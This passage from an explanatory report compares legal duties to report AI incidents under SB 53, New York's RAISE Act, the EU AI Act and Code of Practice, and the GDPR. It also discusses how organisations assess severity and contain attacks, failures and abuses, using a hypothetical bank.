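All of these can follow from an attack, an abuse or a failure. For example, a power grid's control system could destroy a city's transformers because its model estimated demand wrongly, because an intruder fed it false readings, or because an employee used it for sabotage. The deadline would be the same in each case because the harm is the same.

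It is less clear whether "incident or malfunctioning" covers the employee's sabotage, since the system did what its user wanted. The wording gives some support for including it, because "incident" would add nothing if it meant only a malfunction, and harm can follow "indirectly". But the incident must be "of an AI system", which could exclude events where someone only used the system as a tool. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Act does not define "incident" by itself. The text does not settle the question, but the broader reading seems better because a grid operator's regulator needs to know about destroyed transformers whatever the employee intended.

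The question hardly matters for most deepfake scams, because Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Mengesha and colleagues explain that developers and deployers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, while developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. Neither the national authorities nor the AI Office has to combine or publish the reports. Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so a company also has to check when the reporting duty begins for its system.

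Developers of general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the same deadlines for the Code as in Article 73, plus a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. Here the class does change the deadline. If someone steals a model's weights and injures nobody, a signatory must report the theft within five days under the Code, but has no duty to report it under the first clause of SB 53. The Code also requires signatories to manage the risk that people will use their models for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, so their duty to report presumably covers misuse as well as malfunctions.

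### New York and the competing deadlines

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that notices strange behaviour on 1 March but doesn't decide that it qualifies until 20 March would have until 23 March to report it. A slow investigation could therefore delay the report, unless regulators insist on a prompt decision. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*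 (2026).

Illinois has also passed a law on reporting frontier AI incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the main duties, including one from data protection law.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
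| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | EU AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | Data protection authority | Usually 72 hours |

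In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The report must explain why the incident qualifies, so the developer in effect has to choose which clause the incident falls under.

### Data breaches and discrimination

Data breach law usually depends more on what happened to the data than on the AI system. Under the GDPR, a breach can be accidental or unlawful, so the bank would generally have 72 hours to tell the regulator in either case, whether a stranger tricked its chatbot into revealing a customer's balance or the chatbot gave the balance to the wrong person by mistake. The bank would not have to report a breach that was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell the customers. Many US state laws focus on someone obtaining data without authorisation, which fits an attack more obviously than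 a failure.

In their O'Reilly article, Burt and Hall warned that AI incidents could trigger such laws, and that the US Federal Trade Commission can hold a company liable for failing to take reasonable security measures. It can matter little whether the AI was at fault. In the Instagram case, Meta sent breach notices to state attorneys general while maintaining that its AI assistant had worked properly.

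Intent matters more in discrimination law. US employment law distinguishes between disparate treatment, where an employer treats people differently because of a trait such as race, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice has an unjustified unequal effect. EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Suppose the bank uses a model to screen job applicants. A manager who sets a stricter threshold for one ethnic group commits an abuse, and the applicants have a case of disparate treatment. If the model works against that group because of poor training data, this is a failure, but the applicants may still have a case of disparate impact even though nobody meant harm.

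### One break-in and several duties

Suppose an intruder enters the bank's network in France, copies the records of 5,000 loan applicants and adds false records to the training data. The bank's loan model then unlawfully disadvantages applicants from one minority. The bank discovers all of this on 1 June.

| Law | What matters | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The copied records | Tell the regulator by 4 June, and the applicants without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
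| AI Act, if Article 73 applies | Discrimination by a high-risk system | Report to the national authority by 16 June |
| Discrimination law | The rejected applications | Prepare for claims from applicants |
| SB 53 | Nothing, as the bank has not trained a frontier model | Nothing |

If the bank is listed in the United States, it may have to tell investors too. A team that labelled the event only as an attack might send the breach notice on time and miss the discrimination.

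*When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 data breach at OpenAI that exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, opened an investigation and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but said it believed it complied with the GDPR. It restored the service that spring after fixing several of the violations, but the investigation continued.

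### Judging how serious an incident is

Legal thresholds don't specify how many people an organisation should assign to an incident. For this decision, Burt and Hall recommend considering materiality (probability times impact, which they applied to the tumour model) and preparedness (how far the organisation has anticipated the harm and reduced it in advance). The table gives invented figures for two problems with the bank's chatbot.

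| Problem | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment dates | 90% | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Leak of customers' balances | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |

The leak deserves more attention than the wrong dates, although it is much less likely. If the bank adds an alarm that disconnects the chatbot when it opens more than ten accounts in one conversation, the cost of a leak falls to $100,000 and its materiality to $5,000, so the wrong dates become the bigger problem. A prepared organisation can often manage with a smaller response, whereas an unprepared one first has to work out what happened.

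Once a leak has begun, staff need to know how likely it is to continue, not how likely a leak is in a given year. If there is a 50% chance that the leak will continue overnight and cost another $400,000, the expected loss is $200,000. Closing the chatbot until morning would be worthwhile even if it cost $10,000 in lost business. Some harms are hard to express in dollars, and Burt and Hall also consider the sensitivity of the data and threats to health and safety.

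Hall, Curtis and Pandey's O'Reilly chapter adds the Hand rule, which comes from an American court case of 1947 about a drifting barge. In the judge's version, a party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the resulting loss. For a precaution that only reduces the harm, the right comparison is with the expected loss it prevents. The bank's alarm prevents $95,000 of expected loss a year. If it costs $15,000 a year, leaving it out would be negligent.

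The chapter applies the Hand rule more loosely, to severity. It rates an incident as more severe if it causes a larger loss, and less severe if the operators took more care to reduce losses. This mixes up damage and blame, since a customer who loses $5,000 is no better off if the bank was careful. It makes more sense to use expected harm to decide how urgently to respond, and the Hand rule afterwards to decide whether a failure was an accident or negligence.

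### First steps for each class

The chapter divides incident response into six phases: preparation, identification, containment, eradication (removing the cause), recovery and lessons learned. Containment, according to the chapter, depends on whether the incident came from an outside adversary, an internal failure or an abuse. The table gives typical first steps.

| Class | First step | Evidence to save | Who to contact early |
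|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Decide whether to watch the intruder or block them | Access logs, prompts, and copies of the model and its data | Owners of other systems the intruder may have reached |
| Failure | Switch to a manual process or simple rules | Inputs, outputs and the version of the model | People who received wrong results |
| Abuse | Close the abuser's accounts and warn victims | Account records and messages | Police, and other companies whose services the abuser used |

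In-Q-Tel's guidebook says that a response policy for attacks should cover what Brennen calls "surveillance vs. interdiction". Surveillance means letting the intruder continue while staff find out how they got in and what else they can reach, and interdiction means cutting the intruder off. If an intruder reads 200 of a bank's customer records an hour, six hours of surveillance exposes another 1,200 customers. But if the bank blocks the one stolen password it knows about, the intruder may return with a second. Surveillance is easiest to justify when the bank can quietly replace the real records with fake ones. The policy should also include chain of custody instructions, which set out who handles affected systems and data, so that a court can trust the evidence later.

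Leaving a failing system running to watch it makes little sense, because each extra hour only produces more errors. The O'Reilly chapter suggests temporarily replacing a discriminatory system with a trusted rule-based one. Arkansas could have gone back to having nurses assess people's home-care needs. But a manual process needs spare staff. If the bank's loan model handles 1,000 applications a day and its clerks can review 150, 850 applications a day will have to wait, unless the bank has planned a simple rule for the easy cases.

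An abuse often involves a system that the victim's organisation does not control. If a fraudster clones a relative's voice to trick a bank customer into transferring money, the bank can't switch off the cloning tool, but it can freeze the transfer and warn the customer. The company that made the tool can close the fraudster's account and look for the same person's other accounts.

### How organisations respond in practice

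Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 records of AI incidents from three public databases, each with one news article, and used a language model to find the reported responses. The model found none in 2,803 records (29%). It labeled nearly all the others (6,893) with up to five of 32 types of response.

Investigating the incident was the most common response, appearing in about 33% of the sorted records. The table shows how often four broader categories appeared, with ranges covering the three databases.

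| Response | Share of sorted records |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action, such as lawsuits, arrests and official orders | 33.5–44.6% |
| Restricting or withdrawing a system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Withdrawing or restricting the system thus appeared in at most about a quarter of these records. Organisations may follow the advice to contain harm more often than this suggests, because some containment falls under a separate type, "incident response and recovery", which appeared in about 31% of the sorted AI Incident Database records. Engineers also fix many systems without telling anyone, while lawsuits are public. Denial is probably undercounted too, because a company that says nothing seldom makes the news.

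The labels are fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 300 records and agreed with a kappa of 0.76, and the language model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. But the study records what articles reported, including promises, and doesn't measure whether a response worked. The figures also combine attacks, abuses and failures, so we can't tell from them whether organisations choose the right first step for each.

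### Contain the harm first, then classify it

The usual advice is to start responding before anyone knows the cause. *AI incident response plans*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends dealing with the immediate damage, then pausing the system, using temporary alternatives and starting to document what happened. This makes sense because, as Brennen points out, AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause can take weeks. Organisations therefore need a short-term containment plan for each system before they deploy it.

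Mistaking a failure for an attack, or an attack for a failure, can make an incident worse. Suppose the bank's chatbot is revealing the balances of 40 customers an hour. If the cause is a software error but the security team assumes an attack and leaves the chatbot running for 12 hours to watch the intruder, another 480 customers have their balances exposed. If there is an intruder but the engineers assume an error, they may restart the chatbot from a clean copy and erase the logs. The intruder can then return with the same stolen password, which the logs would have revealed.

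The bank can avoid both mistakes by starting with steps that help in either case. It can disconnect the chatbot from account data, save the logs and a copy of the system before changing anything, and contact the affected customers. Disconnecting the chatbot may alert an intruder, but that risk is usually worth taking while customers are being harmed. It is harder to justify if the intruder has looked around but done no damage yet.

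Containing an incident before classifying it has two limits. Pausing a system can itself do harm, for example if a hospital uses it to decide which patients to see first and has no backup process. Staff also need a rough idea of the class to know what to contain. For example, disconnecting a company's chatbot would not help customers who are receiving fake calls in a cloned voice. A quick provisional label is therefore part of containment, provided staff are willing to change it.

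The same applies to legal reports, since a 72-hour deadline can pass weeks before anyone understands the cause. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company can therefore report the harm on time, list the cause as "unknown" or "suspected attack", and correct the cause later.
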